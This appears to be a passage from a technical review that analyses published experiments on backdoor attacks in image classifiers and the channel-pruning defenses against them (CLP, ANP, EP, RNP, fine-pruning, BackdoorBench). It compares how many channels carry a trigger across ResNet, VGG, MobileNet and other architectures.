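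### Checking the poisoning rates

The Lipschitz paper's comparison of poisoning rates could show whether a clean-label backdoor becomes harder to prune when the attacker alters fewer images, but it depends on the row labels, and the 1% and 10% labels are probably swapped, as explained earlier. Results from the undefended networks support this. More poisoning should strengthen the attack, but for all five attacks, the network in the row labeled 1% has an equal or higher ASR than the one in the row labeled 10%, as well as lower clean accuracy. The blend, for example, has an ASR of 100% in the row labeled 1% and 83.63% in the row labeled 10%.

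However, the label-consistent network in the pre-activation paper has a clean accuracy of 94.99% and an ASR of 98.83%. These figures exactly match the row labeled 10%, which is also that paper's default.

Both papers define the poisoning rate as a share of the whole training set. In a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, a rate of 10% would mean altering every plane image. The same rate would be impossible on Tiny ImageNet, where the target class makes up only 0.5% of the images, so Zheng and colleagues must have counted differently there, perhaps as a share of the target class. A tenth of the plane images is 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, so the same network could have a poisoning rate of 10% or 1%, depending on the count used. This difference in counting would reconcile the two papers, but the explanation is a guess.

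The most heavily poisoned network also seems unlikely to have been trained without any unmarked planes, since it still classified 93.14% of clean images correctly. The order of the rows is therefore more certain than the rates.

| Rate as printed | Likely rate | Clean accuracy before CLP | ASR before CLP | Clean accuracy after CLP | ASR after CLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 94.99% | 98.83% | 93.67% | 10.04% |
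| 5% | 5% | 94.46% | 99.86% | 90.71% | 5.96% |
| 1% | 10% | 93.14% | 100.00% | 91.89% | 2.84% |

With the labels corrected, CLP leaves more of the backdoor when the attacker poisons fewer images, which matches the text of the Lipschitz paper. The label-consistent attack is the only one of the five attacks that follows this pattern at all three poisoning rates. The trend could be chance because there is only one network per rate, and the loss of clean accuracy does not follow the same order.

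EP's result makes it unlikely that the trend is due to lightly poisoned backdoors occupying more channels. On what is very probably the same network as in the first row, EP left an ASR of 0.91% and reduced clean accuracy by 0.57 points, while CLP left 10.04% and reduced it by 1.32. Both EP and CLP could prune at most 470 channels, so there was a set of channels within that limit whose removal lowered the ASR below 1% with less loss of accuracy, and CLP failed to find it. BNP fell between the two, with an ASR of 7.03% and a loss of 0.85 points.

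These channels stand out more clearly in their activations than in their weights, even when triggered images are rare. A clean-label attacker can poison at most 0.5% of Tiny ImageNet, and at that rate a shift of five standard deviations gives a BNP divergence of only about 0.0036. BNP still reduced the ASR to 0.05% in this setting, so either the trigger shifted some channels by much more than five standard deviations, or the harmless channels had even smaller divergences.

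## The same patch attack in ResNet, VGG, SENet and MobileNet

Most of the counts so far come from ResNet-18, so we can't tell from them whether a patch backdoor occupies more channels in some networks than in others. Two groups tested the same attack, a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, on several networks. In 2021, Wu and Wang pruned ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2 with ANP. In 2022, Zheng and colleagues pruned ResNets, VGGs and SENets of several depths with CLP. A SENet multiplies each channel by a factor computed from the layer's average activations.

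Both papers published curves of ASR and clean accuracy but not the number of channels removed. The CLP results imply that at most about 1% of the channels in VGG-16 carry the backdoor, but they don't establish that a patch backdoor is more concentrated in VGG-16 than in ResNet-18.

### From percentages to channels

Wu and Wang report pruning as a percentage of the network but give the total number of channels only for ResNet-18. The totals for the other networks come from adding up the channels in their standard layer lists. VGG-19, for example, has two layers of 64 channels, two of 128, four of 256 and eight of 512, for a total of 5,504. Versions adapted to small images can differ by a few hundred channels, and the table leaves out fully connected layers.

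| Network | Convolutional layers | Channels | 5% of the channels | Convolutional weights | Weights per channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20 | 4,800 | 240 | 11.2 million | 2,300 |
| ResNet-50 | 53 | 26,560 | 1,328 | 23.5 million | 880 |
| VGG-16 | 13 | 4,224 | 211 | 14.7 million | 3,500 |
| VGG-19 | 16 | 5,504 | 275 | 20.0 million | 3,600 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 52 | 17,056 | 853 | 2.2 million | 130 |

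MobileNet-V2 has a fifth of ResNet-18's weights but more than three times as many channels. Most of its blocks widen their input sixfold with one-by-one filters, apply a separate depthwise filter to each channel, then compress the result into a narrow layer. A depthwise filter has nine weights, while an ordinary three-by-three filter with 512 input channels has 4,608.

The total for MobileNet-V2 also overstates how many channels a defender can remove independently, because it counts 7,136 depthwise channels separately from the channels that feed them. Counting each such pair once leaves 9,920 independent units. Pruning 853 channels, nominally 5%, could remove both channels in about 427 pairs or one channel from each of 853 pairs, so it could affect anywhere from 4.3% to 8.6% of these units.

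### Four networks pruned with ANP

Wu and Wang trained the two ResNets and VGG-19 with the settings of their main experiments, and MobileNet-V2 for 300 passes through the data instead of 200. They then pruned each network in one test by removing a fixed percentage of units, starting with those that had the lowest masks, and in another by removing every unit with a mask below a threshold.

ResNet-18 reached a low ASR only after losing 5% of its units, about 240. MobileNet-V2 had a large drop in clean accuracy once it had lost more than 5% (about 850) of its channels. That threshold doesn't show when MobileNet-V2's backdoor failed, which may have been much earlier.

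MobileNet-V2's backdoor probably did fail before that point, because some mask thresholds gave both a low ASR and a high clean accuracy. Those thresholds can't have removed much more than 5% of the network's channels, or accuracy would have dropped. That gives a rough ceiling of 850 channels for MobileNet-V2, compared with 240 for ResNet-18. The patch didn't necessarily occupy more channels in MobileNet-V2, since ANP may have needed to remove only a small part of those 850.

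For ResNet-50 and VGG-19, Wu and Wang state no percentage. They say only that the suitable fraction varies between architectures.

A fixed threshold transferred between networks better than a fixed percentage. Any threshold between 0.2 and 0.5 gave all four networks a low ASR and high clean accuracy. A threshold removes however many units ANP has marked as fragile. If ANP marked 2% of the units in one network and 6% in another, removing a fixed 5% would take an extra 3% of the units from the first and leave a sixth of the marked units in the second.

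The four backdoors may therefore differ in concentration despite the shared threshold, and they may occupy the same number of channels despite the lack of a shared percentage. For example, a patch carried by ten channels would take up 0.21% of the channels in ResNet-18, 0.18% in VGG-19, 0.06% in MobileNet-V2 and 0.04% in ResNet-50.

ANP's optimization also failed to converge on MobileNet-V2 with the usual perturbation budget of 0.4, so Wu and Wang halved it to 0.2. The budget affects which units ANP marks. On the patch backdoor in ResNet-18, a budget of 0.2 left an ASR of 7.45%, compared with 0.45% at the default. The ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 results therefore differ in perturbation budget and length of training as well as architecture.

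Wu and Wang don't explain why the larger budget failed. Plausible causes are the small number of weights per channel and the narrow layers at the ends of MobileNet-V2's blocks, but neither group varied these separately. Depth alone and the number of masks can't explain the failure, because ResNet-50 has one more convolutional layer and more masks than MobileNet-V2, and it converged with a budget of 0.4.

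### At most 47 channels in VGG-16

The best value of CLP's threshold u for VGG-16 was about 9, which limits pruning to one in 82 of a layer's channels. Zheng and colleagues found that this setting did not work on the other architectures, but values between 3 and 4 worked well across all of them.

Rounding that limit down in each layer of VGG-16 gives the following.

| Layer width | Number of layers | Most channels per layer at u = 9 | Total |
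|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 128 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 256 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 512 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| All | 13 | – | 47 |

If the backdoor failed at u = 9, as the word "optimal" implies, then removing at most 47 of the 4,224 channels (1.1%) was enough to disable it. This is strong evidence that the backdoor is concentrated in a few channels, because the limit of 47 holds for any distribution of scores. The evidence also doesn't depend on CLP ranking the channels well, since a poor ranking would only mean that some of the 47 didn't need to be removed.

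The true number was probably lower, because high scores also raise the layer's standard deviation. Six channels in a layer of 512 can pass u = 9 only if the other 506 have almost identical scores. If the harmless scores vary, and every backdoor channel lies 20 standard deviations of the harmless scores above the harmless mean, the layer can lose at most four channels. This is because with five backdoor channels, none would reach nine standard deviations above the mean when both are calculated over the whole layer.

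The optimal setting is approximate, but the limit doesn't depend much on its exact value. At u = 8 the total would be 53, and at u = 10 it would be 38.

CLP at u = 9 could not prune any channels in VGG-16's first two layers, which explains their zeros in the table. Each layer has 64 channels, and even if one had a high score and the other 63 had identical scores, that channel would be only √63, or about 7.9, standard deviations above the mean. These layers may well contain the first detectors of the patch, yet the backdoor failed even though none of their channels were removed. This weighs against the idea, suggested by Wu and Wang's experiment on handwritten digits, that a defender should look for a patch mainly in the shallow layers.

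Guan and colleagues' upper limit for their variant of VGG-11 was also about 1%, but the two backdoors could still have occupied different shares.

### Why the looser limit for ResNet proves little

The ceiling for ResNet-18 is 275 channels at u = 4 and 470 at u = 3, both far above VGG-16's 47. But the threshold at which a backdoor fails depends on how much the harmless channels vary as well as on the backdoor, so the higher ceilings don't necessarily mean that ResNet spreads the patch more widely.

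If one channel in a layer of 512 carries the backdoor and has a score of 3, and the other 511 have a mean score of 1, the spread of those 511 scores alone determines how far the backdoor channel stands out.

| Standard deviation of the harmless scores | Backdoor channel's distance from the layer's mean, in the layer's standard deviations | Pruned at u = 9? | Pruned at u = 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
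| 0.3 | 6.4 | No | Yes |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | No | Yes |

The backdoor occupies one channel in every row, but a defender who looked only at the highest successful u would calculate a maximum of six backdoor channels for a layer like the first and perhaps 30 or more for a layer like the last. The difference between ResNet and VGG could arise the same way. Zheng and colleagues also found VGG and SENet less sensitive to the choice of u than ResNet, but a wide range of working values likewise reflects the gap in scores, not the number of backdoor channels.

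The upper limit for ResNet-18 is well above the direct count in the pre-activation paper, where EP disabled a patch backdoor in that network by pruning two channels. CLP may have removed as many as 47 channels from VGG-16, but the CLP curves don't come with an exact count for that network, so it could need one or two channels, or 40.

The number of channels pruned also varies between pruning methods on the same network. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023) introduces RNP, in which the defender first trains the network to misclassify clean images, then tries to restore its accuracy by rescaling whole filters, and prunes the filters whose scale falls toward zero. Against BadNets on ResNet-18, RNP pruned 41 channels and left an ASR of 0.20%, while ANP pruned 94 and left an ASR of 0.53%.

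| Source of the count | Rule | Channels or units pruned for a BadNets patch in ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang | ANP | about 240 |
| *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* | ANP | 94 |
| *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* | RNP | 41 |
| Pre-activation paper | ANP | 4 |
| Pre-activation paper | EP | 2 |

These counts come from different stopping points in pruning. By default, RNP prunes until the loss of clean accuracy becomes unacceptable, so its 41 is an upper limit rather than the point at which ASR first fell. Even with ANP alone, the count ranges from four to about 240 for one kind of patch in one architecture. A two- or threefold difference between architectures would mean little unless the comparison used the same ranking rule and stopping point and repeated the training several times.

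ResNet-18 has remained the usual test network. Iwahana and colleagues used it for most of their 2025 comparison, which includes five defenses that try to identify backdoor neurons. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) likewise builds on the premise that particular convolutional components carry a backdoor, though this premise doesn't depend on how many there are. The paper also extends channel masking to vision transformers in a preliminary test.

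### Do shortcuts carry the trigger past a pruned channel?

The most obvious structural difference between ResNet and VGG is ResNet's shortcuts. In VGG, each layer's output is the only input to the next, so pruning channel 17 in a layer removes everything it carries there. In a ResNet, if an earlier block has put the trigger's signal on channel 17, pruning filter 17 in a later block leaves that signal on the shortcut.

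Several layers can thus write to one shared channel. In the widest part of ResNet-18, the last convolution of each of the two blocks and the convolution in the first block's shortcut all write to it, so clearing the channel completely could take three removals. In ResNet-50, the longest group has six blocks, so clearing a channel there could take seven. The overlap that Li, Yu and Yi found between the last two blocks of a ResNet-18 is consistent with this. The extra removals may not be needed, because a defender can also interrupt the signal where a later layer reads it. EP's two-channel result shows that ResNet-18 doesn't always contain many backups.

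Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts*, tested the role of shortcuts directly. They replaced the usual sum in a ResNet-18 block with

output = f(input) + γ · input

where f is the block's convolutional part and γ is between 0 and 1. When they trained the network with a small γ in every shortcut, ASR and clean accuracy hardly changed. A backdoor can therefore form without strong shortcuts, as the success of BadNets in VGG also suggests.

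They then took networks that already had a backdoor and reduced γ in one layer at a time. In some layers, especially two in the middle of the network, this lowered ASR faster than clean accuracy. The sensitive layers were similar for BadNets and WaNet. To build a defense, Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut in the most sensitive layer and retrained that layer on clean images. For the patch attack, they report the results of these two steps separately.

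| Treatment | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: ASR | Traffic signs: clean accuracy | Traffic signs: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.02% | 96.96% | 98.25% | 95.38% |
| Shortcut removed | 14.30% | 0.00% | 97.61% | 0.65% |
| Layer retrained, shortcut kept | 91.82% | 96.73% | 98.32% | 95.10% |
| Shortcut removed and layer retrained | 89.08% | 0.31% | 99.62% | 0.33% |

On CIFAR-10, removing the shortcut reduced the ASR to zero, but this means little by itself because the network could then barely classify anything. On traffic signs, removing one shortcut almost eliminated the backdoor and reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the trigger's signal depended on a connection that the network hardly used to classify clean images.

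A shortcut carries all of a layer's channels at once, so the experiment identifies a route the backdoor uses but not how many channels on that route carry it. The result still weakens the suggestion that shortcuts make a patch backdoor hard to remove by offering many alternative routes, because the remaining routes in the traffic-sign network were not enough to keep the attack working.

The usual SENet is a ResNet with the channel-scaling modules added, and it keeps the shortcuts. If the CLP paper used that design, shortcuts alone can't explain why ResNet had the narrowest working range of u, because SENet also has them and its range was wider. The scaling modules might change the distribution of weight scores, but the paper doesn't test this.

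*BadRes* (2022) describes residual connections as a weakness and presents an attack that deliberately amplifies the backdoor's signal through them. The attack reached an average ASR of 97% on networks with residual connections. This result shows what an attacker can achieve by targeting those connections, but it doesn't measure how many channels a backdoor uses after ordinary training on poisoned images.

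### Batch normalization and the scores

Batch normalization could make backdoor channels easier to find without changing their number. For a channel with convolution output z, it computes

γ · (z − m)/s + β

where m and s are the recorded mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are values that the network learns. (This γ is a separate quantity from the shortcut factor above.) Zheng and colleagues combine the convolution and the normalization into one step before they compute CLP's score. The effective weights are then γ/s times the original ones, so doubling γ doubles the score.

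*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) gives some evidence that backdoors affect these normalization parameters. It compares VGG networks with and without batch normalization under an attack on pre-training, the stage before a user adapts a network to a particular task. The parameters had much larger absolute values in backdoored networks than in clean ones, and ResNet showed the same pattern. The paper suggests, explicitly as a guess, that these parameters store the backdoor. If ordinary patch poisoning also enlarges γ in a few channels, CLP would find those channels easily, and differences in u between networks could partly reflect differences in normalization.

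Normalization also changes what ANP prunes. If ANP multiplied all of a channel's weights by 1.4, the normalization step could divide the output by 1.4 and cancel the perturbation. Wu and Wang therefore perturb and mask the scale and shift values γ and β in networks with normalization. Training the same VGG with and without normalization on the same patch and comparing removal counts would directly test how normalization affects concentration, but neither of the two cross-network experiments does this.

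### Small networks and spare capacity

A large network may have enough unused channels for some to respond only to the trigger. In a small network, the same channel may have to respond to both the trigger and ordinary features. Pruning such a channel would remove the backdoor but also reduce clean accuracy.

Chai and Chen (2022) ran the closest test in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, applying ANP to BadNets backdoors in ResNet-18 and in a small VGG with six convolutional layers, each followed by batch normalization. They expect a ten-class network without a backdoor to have an ASR of about 10%, so values near that level count as successful removal.

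| Clean images available to ANP | ResNet-18: clean accuracy | ResNet-18: ASR | Small VGG: clean accuracy | Small VGG: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 87.83% | 97.90% | 85.98% | 97.96% |
| 5,000 | 85.56% | 10.18% | 77.34% | 8.64% |
| 500 | 83.39% | 11.15% | 73.17% | 13.76% |
| 50 | 81.09% | 11.21% | 49.81% | 17.66% |

The attack worked equally well in both networks, but removing it with ANP reduced clean accuracy much more in the small VGG. With 5,000 clean images, the drop was 2.3 percentage points in ResNet-18 and 8.6 in the VGG. With 50 images, it was 6.7 and 36.2 points.

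Chai and Chen attribute the loss to pruning whole channels, which also discards useful information. Their method, AWM, lowers individual weights instead. With 5,000 clean images, the small VGG had a clean accuracy of 83.58% and an ASR of 13.98% after AWM. This fits the idea that the backdoor and ordinary recognition share channels but use partly different weights within them.

But unlike ANP, AWM also reconstructs a possible trigger and can reduce a weight instead of deleting it. Chai and Chen also found that ANP's perturbations pushed predictions toward the target class less clearly in the small VGG than in ResNet-18. ANP therefore probably ranked channels less accurately in the VGG, and it may have pruned useful channels that had nothing to do with the backdoor. The experiment can't distinguish shared channels from badly ranked ones.

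The cause, whatever it is, isn't common to all VGGs, because ANP worked on Wu and Wang's much deeper VGG-19 without a large loss of accuracy. Chai and Chen suspect that depth matters more than the number of weights, because ANP's disadvantage was somewhat smaller in ShuffleNet V2 and MobileNet V2, which are deeper but have fewer weights. However, those tests used other attacks and only ten clean images.

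*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* lists lightweight networks such as EfficientNet among RNP's failures, because reducing ASR there without retraining lowered clean accuracy too much. As with MobileNet-V2 under ANP, accuracy could fall because the network has few ordinary channels to spare, even if the backdoor occupies very few channels.

Other work links a model's capacity to whether a backdoor can form at all. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) studies federated learning, in which many participants jointly train one model. It reports that attackers found it harder to insert a backdoor into thinner networks, and that smaller models also did worse at their main task. In a theoretical analysis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) defines memorization capacity as, roughly, the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that a class of models can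 memorize on top of a correct classifier. If that capacity is above zero for the relevant triggered images, a successful backdoor exists. If it is at least k, an attacker can carry out k attacks with k different triggers at once.

The theorem shows that some model in the class can contain the backdoor, but not how training distributes it among channels. With less spare capacity, a network might concentrate the trigger in a few channels, or it might use more channels for both the trigger and normal classification. To tell which happens, one could train one architecture at several widths with the same patch, rank the channels with a good rule, and count how many must be removed to disable the backdoor.

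Depthwise filters and expansion layers may add a difficulty specific to MobileNet-V2. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) studies a different kind of attack, in which the backdoor stays dormant until the user compresses the network. Pruning 10% of the weights reliably activated the backdoor in most of the architectures tested, but MobileNet-V2 required 50% on both image datasets. The paper points to the expansion layers, which contain many small weights. If pruning removes the smallest weights first, it could delete a large share of MobileNet-V2 before changing its behavior much. These percentages measure how many individual weights must be pruned to activate a backdoor, so they can't be converted into the number of channels that must be pruned to remove one. They are still another example of the same pruning percentage affecting MobileNet-V2 differently from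 other networks.

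## Benchmark suites that cross attacks with networks

The comparisons of networks so far used a single attack. Separating the effect of the trigger from that of the network takes many attacks, each planted in several networks with the same code. BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, comes closest to this. Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *BackdoorBench* (2022), crossed eight attacks with nine defenses, five poisoning rates, four datasets and five networks. With the undefended networks included, that makes 8,000 evaluations. (This is a different group from Wu and Wang.)

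The results are defense scores. The 2022 paper gives channel counts for only one attack, SIG, in one network.

The five networks differ widely in architecture. PreAct-ResNet18 is a ResNet-18 that normalizes before each convolution rather than after. VGG-19 is the original version, without batch normalization. DenseNet-161 passes each layer's output directly to all later layers in the same block. EfficientNet-B3 and MobileNetV3-Large are compact networks that, like MobileNet-V2, rely on depthwise convolutions.

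Two of the nine defenses, FP and ANP, prune channels. Another defense, plain retraining on clean images, is a useful control for FP. The 2022 edition did not include CLP, EP, BNP or RNP.

Wu and colleagues name TrojanZoo, which has 8 attacks and 14 defenses, as the earlier suite most similar to theirs. They say its attack analyses deal mainly with trigger size, trigger transparency and data complexity.

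### Seven attacks in five networks

*Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, gives the full CIFAR-10 results. The grid below uses a poisoning rate of 5%. At 10%, a clean-label attacker would have to alter all 5,000 airplane images in the training set, which causes problems.

Each cell gives the ASR in percent before any defense, after FP and after ANP.

| Attack | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG-19 | EfficientNet-B3 | MobileNetV3-Large | DenseNet-161 |
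|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.74 / 17.47 / 0.34 | 94.36 / 90.32 / – | 5.89 / 3.88 / 5.89 | 90.00 / 88.03 / 2.14 | 79.87 / 67.23 / 0.81 |
| Blended | 99.61 / 98.87 / 11.98 | 97.98 / 97.93 / – | 74.83 / 40.16 / 74.83 | 97.33 / 93.77 / 85.10 | 96.62 / 97.39 / 8.52 |
| WaNet | 85.50 / 26.10 / 0.57 | 3.96 / 1.66 / – | 6.54 / 9.50 / 6.54 | 2.89 / 6.04 / 1.68 | 36.49 / 2.20 / 0.93 |
| SSBA | 94.91 / 87.14 / 0.66 | 81.19 / 78.61 / – | 9.90 / 4.92 / 9.90 | 69.64 / 49.07 / 13.74 | 60.30 / 60.28 / 1.87 |
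| IAB | 90.20 / 52.74 / 2.22 | 71.66 / 52.58 / – | 76.47 / 92.27 / 68.93 | 81.37 / 11.82 / 4.00 | 79.39 / 23.92 / 5.03 |
| Label-consistent | 99.50 / 96.71 / 5.06 | 43.06 / 38.50 / – | 4.21 / 5.24 / 4.21 | 95.91 / 89.06 / 1.58 | 13.72 / 18.38 / 7.73 |
| SIG | 97.09 / 99.79 / 0.21 | 96.76 / 97.72 / – | 99.14 / 99.90 / 99.14 | 96.22 / 39.13 / 91.87 | 95.21 / 99.63 / 1.07 |

The next table gives clean accuracy in the same order.

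| Attack | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG-19 | EfficientNet-B3 | MobileNetV3-Large | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.64 / 92.47 / 87.24 | 89.83 / 89.81 / – | 65.64 / 65.25 / 65.63 | 83.18 / 83.10 / 80.28 | 85.45 / 85.64 / 76.93 |
| Blended | 93.67 / 93.46 / 88.00 | 90.41 / 90.21 / – | 60.01 / 60.17 / 60.03 | 83.42 / 83.23 / 79.78 | 86.13 / 86.12 / 79.02 |
| WaNet | 91.76 / 92.14 / 87.21 | 89.25 / 90.25 / – | 75.39 / 22.92 / 75.38 | 79.32 / 25.72 / 77.00 | 83.47 / 85.60 / 78.95 |
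| SSBA | 93.27 / 93.05 / 87.53 | 89.93 / 89.81 / – | 54.95 / 55.34 / 54.95 | 82.61 / 83.11 / 81.30 | 84.85 / 85.08 / 79.57 |
| IAB | 91.52 / 91.89 / 91.54 | 89.34 / 89.90 / – | 69.70 / 70.82 / 67.50 | 74.68 / 81.66 / 69.82 | 84.85 / 85.15 / 80.35 |
| Label-consistent | 93.29 / 93.38 / 84.07 | 89.08 / 89.34 / – | 64.51 / 64.17 / 64.52 | 84.22 / 84.10 / 78.74 | 85.48 / 85.73 / 84.12 |
| SIG | 93.64 / 93.27 / 86.64 | 90.41 / 90.55 / – | 58.53 / 58.40 / 58.53 | 83.94 / 83.36 / 78.81 | 86.11 / 86.17 / 80.15 |

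### Backdoors that never formed

In nine of the 35 networks, the attack worked on fewer than half of the triggered images before any defense. EfficientNet-B3 accounts for four of the nine. Its ASR for BadNets is 5.89%, but a network with 65.64% accuracy and errors spread evenly over the other classes would assign about 3.8% of images to the target class even without a backdoor. There was practically no backdoor to remove, so the low ASR after FP is not evidence about FP or concentration.

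EfficientNet-B3 was also a poor classifier when trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. It reached 64.69% accuracy, compared with 93.90% for PreAct-ResNet18, 91.38% for VGG-19, 86.82% for DenseNet-161 and 84.44% for MobileNetV3-Large. Wu and colleagues explain that they trained every network from scratch, without extras such as image augmentation. The code they chose for each network may also matter. They took PreAct-ResNet18 from a repository for small images, but took the other four from a standard library whose versions suit much larger photographs. Those versions shrink a 32×32 image to a single position before the final layer.

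A network that has barely learned to recognize planes may spread a trigger across its channels quite differently from a well-trained one. Comparing EfficientNet-B3 with PreAct-ResNet18 therefore partly means comparing a poorly trained network with a well-trained one.

The training recipe also differs between attacks. In WaNet and IAB, the attacker controls training, and the benchmark gives these two attacks their own learning-rate schedules. With WaNet's recipe, EfficientNet-B3 reached 75.39% clean accuracy, over ten points more than it reached on clean data with the ordinary recipe. Differences between WaNet and BadNets in this network may therefore come from the training procedure as well as the trigger.

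### What fine-pruning adds to retraining

FP did not bring the ASR below 10% in any of the 26 networks where the attack had worked on more than half of the images. The control with plain retraining suggests a reason other than the backdoors occupying a large part of the last layer.

Both defenses used 5% of the training set, or 2,500 clean images. Retraining alone left a lower ASR than FP in 22 of the 26 networks. In MobileNetV3-Large with BadNets, retraining left 8.72% and FP left 88.03%. In VGG-19 with SSBA, retraining left 28.17% and FP left 78.61%. As in Wu and Wang's IAB networks, the retraining step in FP was probably gentler, since plain retraining lowered the clean accuracy of MobileNetV3-Large with BadNets by 5.07 percentage points, while FP lowered it by 0.08.

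In BackdoorBench, this pattern also holds for most attacks and all five networks, so the FP results are nearly useless for estimating how many channels carry a backdoor.

The FP procedure itself appears to have failed in two cases with WaNet, where it reduced clean accuracy to 22.92% in EfficientNet-B3 and 25.72% in MobileNetV3-Large. The benchmark's settings allow a relative drop of at most 10% when choosing how many channels to prune, so the damage may have come after pruning. The same collapse occurred in both networks at 10% poisoning, so a random training failure is unlikely.

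### ANP across triggers and networks

The ANP results are easier to interpret because they don't depend on the strength of a later retraining step. Wu and colleagues ran ANP on only some of the networks, which contained 21 of the 26 working backdoors. It reduced the ASR to below 10% for 14 of these: six of seven in PreAct-ResNet18, all five in DenseNet-161, three of six in MobileNetV3-Large, and none of the three in EfficientNet-B3.

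On EfficientNet-B3, ANP appears not to have pruned at all. For six of the seven attacks, ASR was the same to two decimals before and after ANP, and clean accuracy changed by at most 0.02 points, so any channels it removed must have had almost no effect. Perhaps no mask fell below the threshold, or pruning even the first channels reduced accuracy too much. In either case, we can't infer from SIG's unchanged ASR of 99.14% how many channels its backdoor used.

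ANP did prune MobileNetV3-Large. It removed BadNets and the label-consistent attack, which both use small patches, but left the whole-image Blended and SIG triggers at 85.10% and 91.87%. In PreAct-ResNet18 and DenseNet-161, it easily removed SIG and also removed most of Blended's effect. Whether ANP works therefore depends on both the trigger and the network.

That interaction could mean that a compact network spreads whole-image triggers over more channels, or that ANP was badly tuned. BackdoorBench used a perturbation budget of 0.4 for every network, a value at which ANP had failed to converge on the closely related MobileNet-V2. Rerunning ANP with Wu and Wang's smaller budget would be an easy way to check.

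In all three networks where ANP removed BadNets, the Blended attack had a higher ASR than BadNets after ANP: 11.98% against 0.34% in PreAct-ResNet18, 8.52% against 0.81% in DenseNet-161, and 85.10% against 2.14% in MobileNetV3-Large. Blended also had the higher ASR in all three at 10% poisoning.

BackdoorBench blends in a Hello Kitty picture instead of random noise, so the result is consistent with a cartoon trigger needing more channels than a noise trigger. It is also consistent with a poor ranking of the channels, like the one ANP produced for Zheng and colleagues' noise blend.

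In PreAct-ResNet18, ANP removed Blended less effectively as the poisoning rate fell, leaving an ASR of 2.19% at 10% poisoning, 11.98% at 5%, 37.01% at 1% and 53.54% at 0.5%. The ASR for BadNets stayed below 1% at all four rates. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavier poisoning makes the backdoor more pronounced, so its channels are easier to identify. I find this more plausible than the backdoor spreading over more channels when fewer examples are poisoned, but I can't rule that out without channel counts.

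### Where ANP stopped

ANP's effect on clean accuracy seems to support the idea that clean-label backdoors share channels with ordinary recognition. In PreAct-ResNet18, ANP lowered clean accuracy by 9.22 points for the label-consistent attack and 7.00 for SIG, compared with 5.40 for BadNets. But in Wu and Wang's experiments, the loss was largest for BadNets and smallest for SIG.

But the loss depends on where pruning stops, and Wu and colleagues describe two stopping rules. The 2022 paper gives a fixed mask threshold of 0.2, while the supplement sets the number of channels ANP prunes by tolerating a 10% relative drop in clean accuracy. Under the second rule, a large loss is partly a result of the drop the rule allowed.

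A separate test in the supplement suggests that the main results did not use a threshold of 0.2 throughout. The test varies the threshold on a BadNets network with the same clean accuracy (91.32%) and ASR (95.03%) as the one in the main results at 10% poisoning.

| ANP setting | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.2 | 86.93% | 8.09% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 87.46% | 2.87% |
| Threshold 0.4 | 85.37% | 1.20% |
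| Threshold 0.5 | 80.17% | 0.43% |
| Threshold 0.6 | 70.27% | 0.07% |
| Main results | 84.17% | 0.73% |

The main result falls between the rows for 0.4 and 0.5, not on the row for 0.2. In the 5% grid, ANP also never lowers accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value, which fits the tolerance rule.

The same test also varies the size of the patch. After ANP at a threshold of 0.2, the ASR was 38.08% for a one-pixel trigger and 17.92% for a two-by-two square, but between 4.97% and 8.09% for squares three to five pixels wide. Survival after pruning is therefore probably a poor measure of spread, because it would rank the one-pixel backdoor as the most widely spread of the five, even though a single white pixel should need no more detectors than a larger square. Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to larger squares being easier for defenses to find, although they also make stronger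 attacks.

### A low ASR without recovery

BackdoorBench also reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their true class. After a successful defense, it should rise about as much as ASR falls. If it rises much less, the defense has moved many triggered images from the attacker's target class to other wrong classes, which ASR alone would not show.

The table lists cases where the outcome changed sharply when Wu and colleagues raised the poisoning rate from 5% to 10%.

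| Network, attack and defense | ASR at 5% | Robust accuracy at 5% | ASR at 10% | Robust accuracy at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, label-consistent, FP | 96.71% | 2.60% | 0.44% | 13.32% |
| PreAct-ResNet18, IAB, FP | 52.74% | 44.49% | 0.04% | 44.54% |
| PreAct-ResNet18, BadNets, FP | 17.47% | 77.90% | 57.13% | 41.62% |
| MobileNetV3-Large, Blended, FP | 93.77% | 3.99% | 1.46% | 19.52% |
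| MobileNetV3-Large, SSBA, ANP | 13.74% | 67.24% | 58.59% | 30.71% |
| MobileNetV3-Large, IAB, ANP | 4.00% | 59.12% | 89.17% | 9.12% |

Judged by ASR, FP went from partly failing against IAB to succeeding completely at 10% poisoning. But the network classified the same share of triggered images correctly in both cases, about 44.5%. At 10% poisoning, it still misclassified more than half of them, though no longer as the attacker's class. The images were not too distorted to recognize, since plain retraining gave a robust accuracy of 90.53% on the same network. The trigger evidently still disrupted the pruned network, so channels responding to it remained.

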